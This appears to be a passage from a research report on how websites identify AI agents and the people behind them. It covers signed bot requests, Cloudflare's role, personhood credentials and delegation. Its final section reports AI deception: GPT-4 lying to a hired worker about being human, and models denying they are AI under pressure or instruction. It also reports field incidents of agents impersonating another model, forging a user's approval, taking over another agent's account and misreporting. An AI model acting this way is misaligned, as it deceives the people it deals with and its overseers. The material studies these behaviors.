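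Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for verified status. An operator must identify its bot honestly, with a signature, reverse DNS, or a published address list and a stable User-Agent string. The bot must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping its request rate reasonable. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* announced a system to keep checking whether verified bots obey robots.txt and whether they slow down when a site responds that they are sending too many requests.

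These continuing checks provide some of the evidence of conduct that a signature lacks. They also give an operator something to lose. In the model of when misreporting benefits an operator, the loss L is small for most disguised agents because sites only refuse them. But an operator whose verified agent gets better access could lose that access if Cloudflare detects other requests that the operator has disguised and can connect them to the operator.

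### One company as gatekeeper

Cloudflare co-wrote the draft, checks the signatures, decides which bots count as verified, and sells the tools that sites use to refuse the rest. An operator can therefore follow the protocol and still depend on one company's judgment. In 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity's verified status based on evidence that outsiders couldn't easily check. Even if Cloudflare was right, its decision affected many sites at once.

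Defenders can reply that the protocol doesn't need Cloudflare. An operator publishes its key on its own domain, and any site can fetch the key without registering anywhere or having dealt with the operator before. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) also proposes a standard file in which an agent describes its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. Rival registries could list agents in a common format, and each site could choose which registry to trust. The working group's charter also tells it to avoid "architectural bottlenecks."

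This answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to how sites use it. Few small sites will compare registries, and many will accept whatever their intermediary recommends. Because many popular sites use Cloudflare or Akamai, those two companies' defaults can matter more than the openness of the standard. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, who presented the original case for the work, acknowledged in Montreal that bots' reputations will build up over time and could lead to centralization. John Levine compared the problem to email, where systems for judging senders' reputations are still imperfect after three decades.

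### Small operators and people who run their own agents

Signing requests costs a small company much less than buying a block of addresses. The company needs a domain, a web server for the directory, and software to sign requests and replace keys. Getting anyone to recognize its name may be harder. An early 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, partly so that Cloudflare could find the bot in its sampled data. A new operator would struggle to reach that figure if sites were refusing its requests because it was unknown.

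Daniel Gillmor argued in Montreal that if the contest between sites and disguised bots continues anyway, the scheme would only create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers." Meunier replied to critics there that the work also aims to give bots fair access to the internet. Both could be right, since a signature gives small operators a new way to build a reputation, but large operators already have one.

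Open-source agents are harder to identify because they may have no operator apart from the user. Suppose Ana runs one on her own computer. The project can't give every user the same private key, since one dishonest user could then damage the agent's reputation for everyone. If Ana makes her own key and publishes it on her own domain, her requests can be traced to her, which is why Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to a specific individual. She could otherwise leave her requests unsigned or run the agent through a hosted service that signs for all its customers, though she may have chosen open-source software to avoid depending on such a service.

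*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit its rate without tying a request to a specific sender. This would suit Ana's agent when it reads public pages. It would be less useful to a bank or shop that wants to know whose software is using a customer's account.

### Stolen keys

A thief who obtains an operator's private key can sign requests that sites will attribute to that operator. The protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove it from the directory, and each site will accept the key until it next refreshes its copy of the directory. One directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a stolen key could keep working for that long after the operator discovered the theft. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy,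 but those mainly limit the use of copied signatures, because someone who has the key can make new ones.

The risk is manageable for most page views and more serious for purchases. Operators can shorten how long sites may keep copies of their directories, but sites must then fetch them more often, and an outage of the directory causes more trouble. When the operator publishes both, a site can check the address as well as the signature, so that a thief would also need access to the operator's network. This is a good reason to follow Google's advice and keep the older checks, at least for agents that run in the cloud.

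### Whether signing just makes refusal easier

Meunier and Major say that sites can block a verified identity as they now block an address or a User-Agent string. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) describes controls, available to all its customers since July, that handle search, agent and training bots separately. An operator that signs its agent's requests therefore helps a site put the agent in the right category, which the site may have decided to block entirely. Signatures also make it easier to charge crawlers, because a site has to know whose crawler to bill. Rijo notes that Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots program on the same day in July 2025 that it began testing a system for charging crawlers per page.

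Defenders reply that anti-abuse systems already refuse agents without knowing who runs them. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to the IETF, says that these systems associate automation with abuse, so agents are "guilty by association" even when a site wants their users' business. A signature lets such a site make an exception. The low refusal rate for Anthropic's verified fetcher supports this, although sites recognized that fetcher by its addresses, not by a signature. This reply doesn't apply to an agent like Muse, which Amazon refuses because of who runs it.

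Some visitors also have good reasons to remain anonymous. Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American organization that tests products, checking what prices an anonymous person would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices or block it. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling and said it would be bad to enable a site to block Consumer Reports.

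Meunier and Major answer that signing is voluntary and that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol. They add that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But a standard can't stop sites from doing so once most well-known agents sign, and the Consumer Reports bot would then have to pass as a person.

### An unfinished standard

The IETF's work is behind schedule. The IESG, which oversees the IETF's technical work, announced the working group in *WG Action* (2025) on October 23, 2025. The plan was to have the technical specifications ready for the IESG by April 2026 and operational guidance by August. Less than two weeks later, so many participants in Montreal questioned the purpose of the work that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. One chair, David Schinazi, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many in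 the room disagreed with the charter.

The group returned to use cases at a meeting in April 2026. In July, the agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to Web Bot Auth and the anonymous alternative. On September 1, the group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft as its own document, which commits it to working on the text but doesn't make it a standard. Two days later, the group's page still listed the April and August milestones with no documents attached. In November, Rijo reported, without naming the members, that a new coalition was taking agent identity to the IETF.

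Companies already use the scheme, though its details are still changing. For example, the Signature-Agent header had a different format in an earlier version, and some agents still send it that way. Meunier and Major let sites accept the old format but require agents to send the new one.

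## Proving that a person is present or answerable

A signed request shows a shop which operator's agent is visiting. The shop may also want to know whether a person is acting now, whether a person holds the account, or whether a person answers for what the agent does.

The person answerable for an action may not be present when it happens, and someone else may be. Suppose Ana's agent orders a lamp from her account while she sleeps. No person is present, but Ana is answerable for the order because the shop can bill her or close her account. If the agent pays a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA along the way, a person is briefly present, but the stranger has no account at the shop and loses nothing if the order goes wrong. If Ana's brother uses her password without asking, he is present, but the account is Ana's.

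### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which person. It is a kind of anonymous credential, an idea cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s. Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break the best cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. Getting a credential therefore involves an offline step, such as appearing in person or showing a passport that the holder had to appear in person to get.

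An issuer, such as a government or a private organization, must try to give each person only one credential. The credential must let the holder use it on many sites without anyone being able to connect those uses, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

These requirements seem to conflict, because a site has to recognize a returning person without learning who it is. Adler and colleagues don't commit to one design, but a standard construction works as follows. Ana shows her passport to an issuer, which checks that it hasn't already given her a credential. Her phone picks a long random number, *k*, and sends the issuer a sealed version of it. The issuer signs it without seeing *k*, so it knows that Ana has a credential but doesn't know her number. Her phone stores the number and the signature.

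Later, Ana joins a forum that allows one account per person. Her phone combines *k* with the forum's address, *s*, using a function *F* that nobody can feasibly reverse:

p = F(k, s).

The result, *p*, is Ana's pseudonym on the forum. Her phone sends it with a zero-knowledge proof that the sender knows a number signed by the issuer and that *p* is the correct result for that number and this forum. The proof reveals nothing else. The forum checks it using the issuer's public key and doesn't need to contact the issuer.

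If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same *p*, and the forum can refuse. If the forum bans her, it only has to store *p* to keep her out. A dating site has a different address, so her phone produces an unrelated pseudonym there, and the two sites can't tell from the credential that they share a member. The issuer can't help them, because it never saw *k*.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so a person could hold several credentials. If a site accepts *m* issuers and allows *c* accounts per credential, one person can open at most *m* × *c* accounts. With four issuers and three accounts per credential, the limit is 12. Somebody who wants 10,000 fake accounts would then need the cooperation of at least 834 people, whereas they could create 10,000 email addresses without anyone's help.

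### Systems in use and in development

World ID is a prominent system of this kind. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans a person's iris to generate a unique proof that they are human, and has offered cryptocurrency as an incentive. Its co-founder, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI, which Adler and Hitzig both listed as an affiliation. Their paper doesn't endorse any particular system and points out that a credential need not use biometrics. It describes British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly relevant implementation.

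In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets people with a World ID delegate it to AI agents. Snow (2026) writes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that the company is "now helping bots borrow a person's humanity." The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that World calls the result a "human-backed agent" and that the toolkit works with Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment protocol for agents.

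World later expanded AgentKit. Unchained reports that a user connects their proof of being human, generates an access key, and links an agent such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw. A website can then confirm that the agent acts for a verified person, but not whether that person is watching.

Cloudflare and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge are working on a related system called PACT. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* explains that a website that knows a visitor's identity well would issue anonymous tokens that the visitor's browser could show to other sites. A shop where Ana has been a customer for years could vouch for her to a newspaper she has never visited, without the newspaper learning who she is or who vouched for her.

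PACT is for agents as well as people. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes an agent presenting a token that a site issued because it knew the agent's user. TechSpot (2026) notes that the question is therefore whether a site should welcome the traffic, not just whether the visitor is human. When the partners announced PACT in June 2026, they had yet to develop and standardize the protocol, according to the press release on Business Wire.

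### Lending and selling

An agent can't enroll for a personhood credential, but Ana can let her agent use hers. She might give it access to the phone that stores *k*, or join the forum herself and hand over the account. The forum's check still succeeds, but it now shows only that a person's credential was used, not that a person is making the request.

Adler and colleagues anticipate this problem and require credentials to expire, or holders to authenticate again periodically, so that nobody can keep someone else's credential indefinitely. This works better against theft than against lending, because a willing lender can pass the check and lend the credential again. For example, a dating app that bans AI from verified accounts would struggle to notice that a member had brought in an agent after signing up. Adler and colleagues suggest that the app look for signs such as round-the-clock activity,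 which means relying on behavioral detection again.

People could also sell access. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms," where people verify accounts and then hand them to AI, much like CAPTCHA-solving services. Limiting each person to a few accounts per site makes this much more expensive than CAPTCHA solving, where one worker can solve them all day and the services charge at most $5 per 1,000. If people wanted $5 each to verify a single account, 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000 and require 1,000 sellers.

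The privacy protections also make it safer to sell access. When a forum bans a seller's pseudonym, the seller's pseudonyms on other sites still work, so a person who never uses the forum loses nothing by selling access to it. Cryptographers could design a way for sites to share bans without sharing names, but then one forum's mistaken ban could shut Ana out of much of the web.

A person who lends a credential to their own agent usually has more to lose than someone who sells one, because they want to keep using the site. A lent credential is therefore better evidence that someone answers for the agent, but the site can't tell whether a credential was lent or sold.

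### Which rules survive lending

A lent credential is still useful for rules that depend on counting people, but much less useful when a site needs a person's own judgment or attention.

A concert might limit each person to two tickets so that they are spread among many fans. If Ana's agent buys two for her, she has received only her share. The rule still works when she lends her credential to an agent because it limits tickets per person, whether a human or an AI buys them. A scalper would need other people's credentials. If each pair of tickets brought a profit of $200, the scalper could pay $50 for each credential and keep $150, so the rule would make scalping more expensive without ending it. Agents may also be faster than people at the checkout. Credentials don't prevent that, but the seller could hold a lottery instead.

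Voting also requires counting people, and the credential would prevent the crudest abuse. Adler and colleagues cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission during its 2017 decision on net neutrality. Under a strict limit per person, producing that many comments would take millions of people. But an online poll that accepts credentials from four issuers could let one person vote four times, and the organizers wouldn't notice because the credentials are unlinkable. Limiting each person to one vote requires either a single issuer or issuers that compare their enrollment records, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

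Vote buying is harder to prevent. A buyer usually can't see how the seller votes in a polling booth, so the seller can take the money and vote freely. But a buyer who gets control of an online credential can cast the vote themselves. This may be tolerable in a poll about a forum's new logo, but is a serious weakness in an election. Even without a sale, a person may tell an agent to choose for them, and then the poll counts the right number of people but partly measures the opinions of AI models.

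A paid survey fails if people lend their credentials to agents, because the researcher is paying for what a person thinks. The credential would stop one operator from posing as 1,000 respondents, but 1,000 real people could still each send an agent to collect the payment. The researcher would also need tests like those of Zhang and colleagues.

A credential that a person can give to an agent is least suited to a human approval step. Suppose a bank requires Ana to approve every payment above $1,000. The bank needs evidence that she is looking at the payment now, and a credential she gave her agent last week doesn't provide it. The bank could instead send the amount and the recipient to her phone and ask for a fingerprint. The phone would keep the signing key in a chip that the agent can't operate, and the signature would cover those details, so the agent couldn't reuse it for another payment.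 Ana would have to be present to approve the payment, though she might still do so without reading the details.

### Linking an agent to its user

Since sites can't reliably prevent people from lending their credentials, they may do better to make the lending visible. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues against systems that try to stop people from passing on their permissions. If Ana has no approved way to authorize her agent, she can still give it her password, and the site then can't tell which of them is using the account.

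Delegation tokens, which name both the user and the agent, already give agents an approved way to act for a user. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, called for agents to use delegated authority instead of impersonating users, but that most agent systems still impersonate them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding agent credentials to existing login standards so that a service can verify who authorized an agent and within what limits.

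The payments company Block has built a similar scheme. Like a delegation token, each request records the user, the software acting for them and the permission granted. The service receiving the request then decides whether to allow that action at that moment, so an agent with permission only to read Ana's orders couldn't place an order just because she can.

These schemes usually reveal the user's account, but a personhood credential could link an agent to a person anonymously. Adler and colleagues describe a marketplace where each agent proves that a real person is behind it. If the person doesn't address harm the agent causes, the marketplace suspends their ability to verify agents. The marketplace could also detect when several agents belong to the same person. In an auction, for example, a buyer might send five agents to make low offers so that the seller underestimates an item's value.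 If all five have to show the same pseudonym, the seller can see that only one person is bidding.

Adler and colleagues expect this to work even if verification is voluntary, because others may suspect that an unverified agent has something to hide. This unraveling argument holds only if nearly every honest user can get a credential.

Anonymous accountability is also limited because a buyer whom the agent has cheated out of $5,000 can't sue a pseudonym, even though the marketplace can suspend it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that holding users legally liable depends on identifying them, which the credential alone doesn't do.

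According to Fortune (2026), a service Cloudflare introduced in August gives a user a permanent web address as an identity, which the user can assign to several agents while remaining pseudonymous if they wish. If the agents show the same address everywhere, shops can recognize the user as a returning customer, but they could also compare records with each other of what the user bought.

### Blocking one user of a shared agent

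Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets a shop block one dishonest user of an agent without blocking everyone else who uses that agent. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the company turns the main credential a visitor enters at login into an opaque code that is different on every site. Cloudflare introduced the feature to fight account fraud by people as well as bots, and its November 2026 paper on agents presents it as a way to deal with agents' users.

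Suppose three people use the same cloud agent to visit a shop that has switched the feature on.

| What the agent does | Account | Code at this shop | Result of blocking code 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a lamp for Ana | ana@example.com | 41 | Goes through |
| Files 60 false refund claims for Ben | ben@example.com | 87 | Blocked |
| Reads a product page for Cara | Not logged in | None | Goes through |

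All three requests may come from the same address under the same agent's signature, so blocking either would stop Ana and Cara too. Blocking code 87 stops only Ben, and because the code comes from his login, the block should also stop him if he returns in an ordinary browser. This rule is based on conduct, so the shop doesn't need to know whether Ben or his agent wrote the false claims.

The code identifies the account in use, so it is evidence for only one of the three claims. Ben can get a new code by opening another account with a new email address. Cloudflare flags throwaway addresses at signup, which helps, but a personhood credential would be stronger because Ben's second account would show the same pseudonym as his first. The feature also can't single out someone like Cara who never logs in. It is available only to enterprise customers of Cloudflare's bot management service, through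 an early-access program, so it doesn't yet help small shops.

Anonymous credentials could fill part of this gap. Cloudflare has described how they would let a site slow down or block one malicious user without identifying anybody, although the IETF's work on them is at an early stage. The agent's operator could give each user a limited supply of untraceable tokens, and the site could require one per page. Cara could then read as much as a person normally would, while a user who tried to copy the whole site would run out of tokens.

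The November paper also announced the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which plans to give standards bodies proposals for linking agents to users. Rijo reports that the paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity, which makes sense because sites need different amounts of information. A newspaper that offers three free articles a month only has to recognize returning readers, while a bank has to know exactly whose money it is moving.

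A link to a user, like a signature, isn't evidence of good behavior. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity system shows who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Ben may have a valid account, a verified agent and a genuine personhood credential when he files his first false claim, though these would help the shop stop the next 59.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

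Many people will hesitate to prove anything about themselves before posting on a forum, especially if they live under a government that punishes dissent. The cryptography protects them well against tracking by the issuer, but less well against surveillance in general, because sites can still recognize people by browser fingerprints or email addresses. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest site might ask users to upload a photo of their ID, supposedly to renew their credential, and people who don't understand the system may comply.

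Enrollment creates a separate risk, because an issuer has to check that each person has not already enrolled. Some governments restricted Worldcoin's data collection on the grounds that it broke local law, though Adler and colleagues note that some of these restrictions have since ended. An issuer can reduce the risk by storing as little data as possible and allowing outside audits.

Defenders of personhood credentials argue that the likely alternative is worse for privacy. If sites can no longer recognize people by their behavior, they may demand government ID or require an account before showing any content, according to a Cloudflare post summarized in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). This is a fair reason to develop the credentials, but sites may not be satisfied with them. A shop that wants to know its customers, for example, may ask for their names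 as well.

People without documents could lose access. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers could rely on other evidence, such as biometrics or a person's social connections, and that sites could require the credential only for extra features. They add that the credential might open services to people who are now excluded for lack of ID. These benefits depend on what sites accept, since a refugee with a credential from a small charity gains nothing if sites accept only passports.

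Device requirements could exclude people in the same way. Sysdesign-wiki reports Cloudflare's own warning that a system now used to prove that someone solved a CAPTCHA could later be used to prove that they have a device approved by Apple or Google. People with older or less common devices would then fail the check even though they are human.

ai.rud.is (2026), a critical commentary on PACT, accepts the cryptography but argues that the plan has no governance model, although everything depends on who may issue tokens. It predicts a "ratchet effect" in which tokens start as a convenience and become a requirement as one site after another tightens its settings, without anyone having decided on the outcome. Security researchers, web archives and users of the privacy browser Tor could lose access because they have no relationship with an issuer. The prediction is speculative, as PACT was still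 only a plan, but Cloudflare's warning about devices describes much the same process.

One response is to divide the power. The IETF's *Web bot auth Glossary* (2025) distinguishes an attester, which evaluates a client, from an issuer, which then provides the credential. If separate organizations do these jobs, neither controls the whole process. Competing issuers also help, because people can leave one they distrust.

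But more issuers also mean more credentials per person. A site that goes from four issuers to 20 weakens its limit on fake accounts by a factor of five. It also has to trust all 20, because an issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist, and the site couldn't tell their pseudonyms from anyone else's. If the site stops accepting an issuer it suspects, it locks out that issuer's honest users along with the fake ones.

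## Whether agents learn to pass as human

An operator can disguise its agent, and a user can tell an agent to pose as a person. An agent might also start claiming to be human without being told to, because similar claims have helped it finish tasks before. Even an operator that wants to declare its agents honestly could then end up running agents that say they are human.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

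The best-known case is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the model the goal of autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, acquiring resources, copying itself and overcoming obstacles). ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces much of what followed.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a person to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for small jobs, along with a debit card and a "fake name," Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser at the time, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what each page showed.

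GPT-4 hired a worker, who opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to have a second copy of itself solve it. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to the worker for help.

After solving one, the worker asked, half joking, whether Mary was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the next puzzle too, but the answer arrived too late to use, and the researcher ended the run.

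The researchers supplied the goal, the false name and the idea of going back to the worker, but GPT-4 came up with the lie. The published part of the prompt contains no instruction to hide that it is an AI. However, ARC Evals withheld the wording of the opening instructions, and the false name was a strong hint to pass as human. This single run shows that a model could lie about being an AI to get a task done, but not how often it would do so or whether training had taught it to.

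### The argument in four premises

The argument that agents will learn to do this more generally goes as follows:

1. Developers train agents, and operators choose them, largely for completing tasks.
2. Claiming to be human sometimes completes a task that honesty would not.
3. Whoever grades the agent's work does not reliably notice the claim or penalize it.
4. An agent that learns the behavior on some tasks carries it over to others.

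Training strengthens whatever behavior came before a success, so an agent will make more false claims if they come before enough successes. The argument doesn't assume that the agent wants to deceive anyone. It can fail if even one of its premises is weak. For example, a grader that caught every false claim could train the behavior out of an agent, even if lying would otherwise help it succeed.

### Rewards for finishing the task

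Task completion is almost certainly a large part of what developers reward, though they also train models to be honest. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the company's rules. A model can also produce the right output in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) cites earlier research in which agents optimizing for engagement on social media learned to post misleading content. Users' choices can have a similar effect without further training, because a user who tries two shopping agents will probably keep the one that gets into more shops.

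Strong evidence shows that agents benefit from posing as human in web requests. An agent that gives a browser's name instead of its own regains most of the access it would lose by declaring itself. The evidence is much weaker for claims a model makes in conversation. A worker solved a puzzle for GPT-4 after it lied about being a robot, but the worker might have done so even if GPT-4 had told the truth.

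The obvious test is to give a model a task that it will lose if it admits to being an AI, and compare its answers with those of a model that loses nothing by admitting it. The main experiments on AI self-disclosure from 2025 and 2026 varied the model's role and instructions, but not what it stood to lose.

Other research does suggest that pressure makes models less honest in general. *DecepEval* (2026) finds that agents deceive more under conditions meant to induce deception than under neutral ones, in all three kinds of task it covers. In one coding task, the agent under neutral conditions admitted that it had not delivered the work, while the agent under pressure was deceptive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio for a struggling company and received an insider tip. When its manager later asked for a report, the model sometimes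 hid the real reason for its trade, although nobody had told it to.

*Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one case, an agent tries to keep an employee off a job without revealing that a colleague there has harassed her. The study distinguishes false claims from misdirection, in which the agent says only true things but gives another reason in place of the real one. This distinction also applies when an agent is asked whether it is an AI. GPT-4 made a false claim, while an agent that answers "I'm calling for Ana" when a shop asks if it is a person has misdirected the shop. A test that checks only for false claims would miss the misdirection.

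### What models answer when someone asks

Four studies measured how often models admit to being AIs.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, assigned 16 openly downloadable models human careers, such as neurosurgeon or financial advisor, and asked about their expertise, including how they had acquired their knowledge. None of the questions asked directly whether the model was an AI. Diep collected 19,200 answers, including some from models with no assigned career, and counted those in which the model acknowledged being an AI.

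*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with direct questions such as "Are you an AI?" The researchers told the models to keep up a human persona, then asked each one five such questions 20 times.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 20 versions of the question and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Some prompts called the model a helpful assistant, some told it to act as a 20-year-old called Jane, and some also ordered it never to say it was an AI.

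The largest of the four is *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers collected 3,152 responses from people in 49 countries who had to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They put the direct questions from these responses to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. They then tested the six most forthcoming models under different instructions, and the table gives those results.

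| Study | Neutral instructions | Assigned a role | Told to seem human or hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diep | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| Gausen and colleagues | Near 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, six models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

The percentages measure how often models admitted to being AI. Many of the other answers were evasive rather than lies, and in Diep's study a model could answer the question about its expertise without mentioning that it was an AI.

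Claude Opus 4.6 admitted to being an AI close to 90 percent of the time under neutral instructions, but less than 5 percent of the time when a one-sentence instruction told it not to. Gausen and colleagues tried adding a line that told models always to disclose that they were AIs when asked, but models admitted it less than 25 percent of the time if the prompt also ordered them to hide it.

More specific instructions increased disclosure when nothing contradicted them. In Diep's study, models playing neurosurgeons acknowledged being AIs in 22.7 percent of answers. The rate rose to 66.6 percent when Diep told them to answer honestly if anyone asked about their true nature, but only to 26.2 percent with a general instruction to prioritize honesty. The models could evidently admit to being AIs while playing the role, but didn't treat a general instruction to be honest as requiring it.

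These results mostly show obedience. A model that claims to be Jane because its operator told it to be Jane hasn't learned that lying works. The neutral condition is more relevant to the learning argument, and most models in it readily say they are AIs. Training on tasks would have to overcome that strong existing habit before models learned to pass as human.

One result from *RealityTest* comes closer to a model lying because honesty would interfere with its task. Models disclosed that they were AI less often in roles modeled on scams than in customer service roles, although neither kind of prompt mentioned disclosure. Admitting to being a chatbot would defeat the scam. The models may have avoided disclosure to complete the task, or they may have inferred that the operator wanted them to avoid it and complied.

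In the assigned roles, GPT-4o admitted to being an AI 13 percent of the time, and the later GPT-5.1 did so 86 percent of the time. If training on tasks steadily taught models to pass as human, we would expect the later model to admit it less often. The researchers suggest that OpenAI made different training decisions for the two models. But the study tested conversation, so GPT-5.1 might still behave differently as an agent with an order to place. All four studies predate the models released since June 2026.

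A high rate of honest answers protects only people who ask. In just 31 percent of the responses the researchers collected, people asked directly whether the other party was an AI. In others, they asked about its personal life or set it a challenge, and in 37 percent they didn't explicitly probe its identity.

### Whether graders notice

Software can fairly easily detect a claim to be human when told to look for one. *RealityTest* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort answers into admissions, evasions and claims to be human. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.895, where 1 is perfect. A developer could use a similar grader during training to penalize every false claim it found. Gausen and colleagues propose rewarding "identity honesty" in this way, though they warn that models may just learn to recite stock phrases about being an AI.

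The premise about graders therefore depends on whether developers look for these claims and what they let the grader see. If a grader checks only whether the lamp was ordered, the agent can get full marks however it persuaded the seller. *DecepEval* raises the same concern about people who receive an agent's final report without seeing the steps behind it. Even a grader that reads the whole conversation will miss a false browser name in a web request unless the record includes the request.

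Outsiders know little about what graders check in practice. OpenAI notes that its published rules are not a complete account of how it trains its models. A developer could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing how often its agents claim to be human during training and how those claims affect their scores.

### Whether the behavior carries over

There is better, though indirect, evidence that dishonest habits spread to new settings. Ye and Steinhardt trained one version of a model on bad advice and insecure code, and another on good advice and secure code. They put both into three simulated competitions, in which agents marketed products, ran rival chatbots or shared a fishery. All the agents had instructions to follow the rules and could report violators, whom the system then removed.

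The agents trained on bad data broke the rules more often in all three settings, although none of their training concerned marketing or fishing. Their violations included fake endorsements from users, which come close to posing as people. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, they also filed many false reports against rivals. In the fishery, where agents benefited when those that overfished were removed, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this behavior was strategic, because the agents lied more where lying helped them.

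This supports the idea that a model can carry dishonesty from one setting to a very different one. But the training data was harmful from the start, whereas the learning argument concerns a model that is trained on ordinary tasks and learns by chance that a lie is useful. In a closer case cited by Ye and Steinhardt, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that broad misbehavior can arise when a model learns to exploit flaws in how developers score its work, even without deliberately harmful data.

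The disclosure experiments give a reason to expect less carryover. In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question explained more of the variation in text models' answers than the choice of model did. Diep found that the same model could be much more open about being an AI as a financial advisor than as a neurosurgeon. If honesty about being an AI depends this much on context, an agent could learn to claim to be human on one kind of website and still answer truthfully on the phone.

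### Reports from everyday use

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for AI misbehavior outside the laboratory. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge didn't intend, but they also counted behavior that was only covert or only unintended. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they gathered about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Automated screening reduced these to 183,420, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9 for how credibly each showed scheming or related behavior. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

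Several involved a false identity or false authority:

- An agent that had failed to start Claude Opus, as its user had asked, pretended to be Opus for seven hours.
- Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and later told the user that the message had come from them.
- An agent that had lost its access to Discord, a chat platform, took over another agent's account and kept posting.

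None of the incidents in the researchers' table of examples involves an agent plainly claiming to be human. The closest case involves an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing them of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice." Some posts about the incident also said the agent resubmitted the work under a different persona, which would be misreporting even if the new persona didn't claim to be human. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that they weren't designed to produce this behavior.

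Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Screenshots can be fake, and an agent that ignores an instruction may have misunderstood it. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, compared with 1.7-fold for posts that passed the first screening. The researchers caution that the increase could reflect wider use of agents or changes in what people report, as well as changes in the models.

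The method is also poorly suited to finding agents that pass as human. People on X post what surprises them, and someone fooled by an agent doesn't know that anything surprising happened. The agent's user might see the lie in a transcript, but has little reason to complain if it got them a table at a full restaurant. We can therefore infer little about how common such cases are from their absence in the examples.

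### The developers' rules

Some developers forbid models from denying that they are AIs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the constitution tells Claude to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know," even when playing another AI persona. It also forbids Claude from deceiving "the human" into thinking they are talking with a person.

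These rules seem to be written mainly for chatbots. When Ana's agent phones a restaurant, Ana is the user, but the employee who answers is still a human in the conversation, so the broader rule probably covers the call. It is much less clear that either rule covers a checkbox on a web form, where the agent isn't talking to a person.

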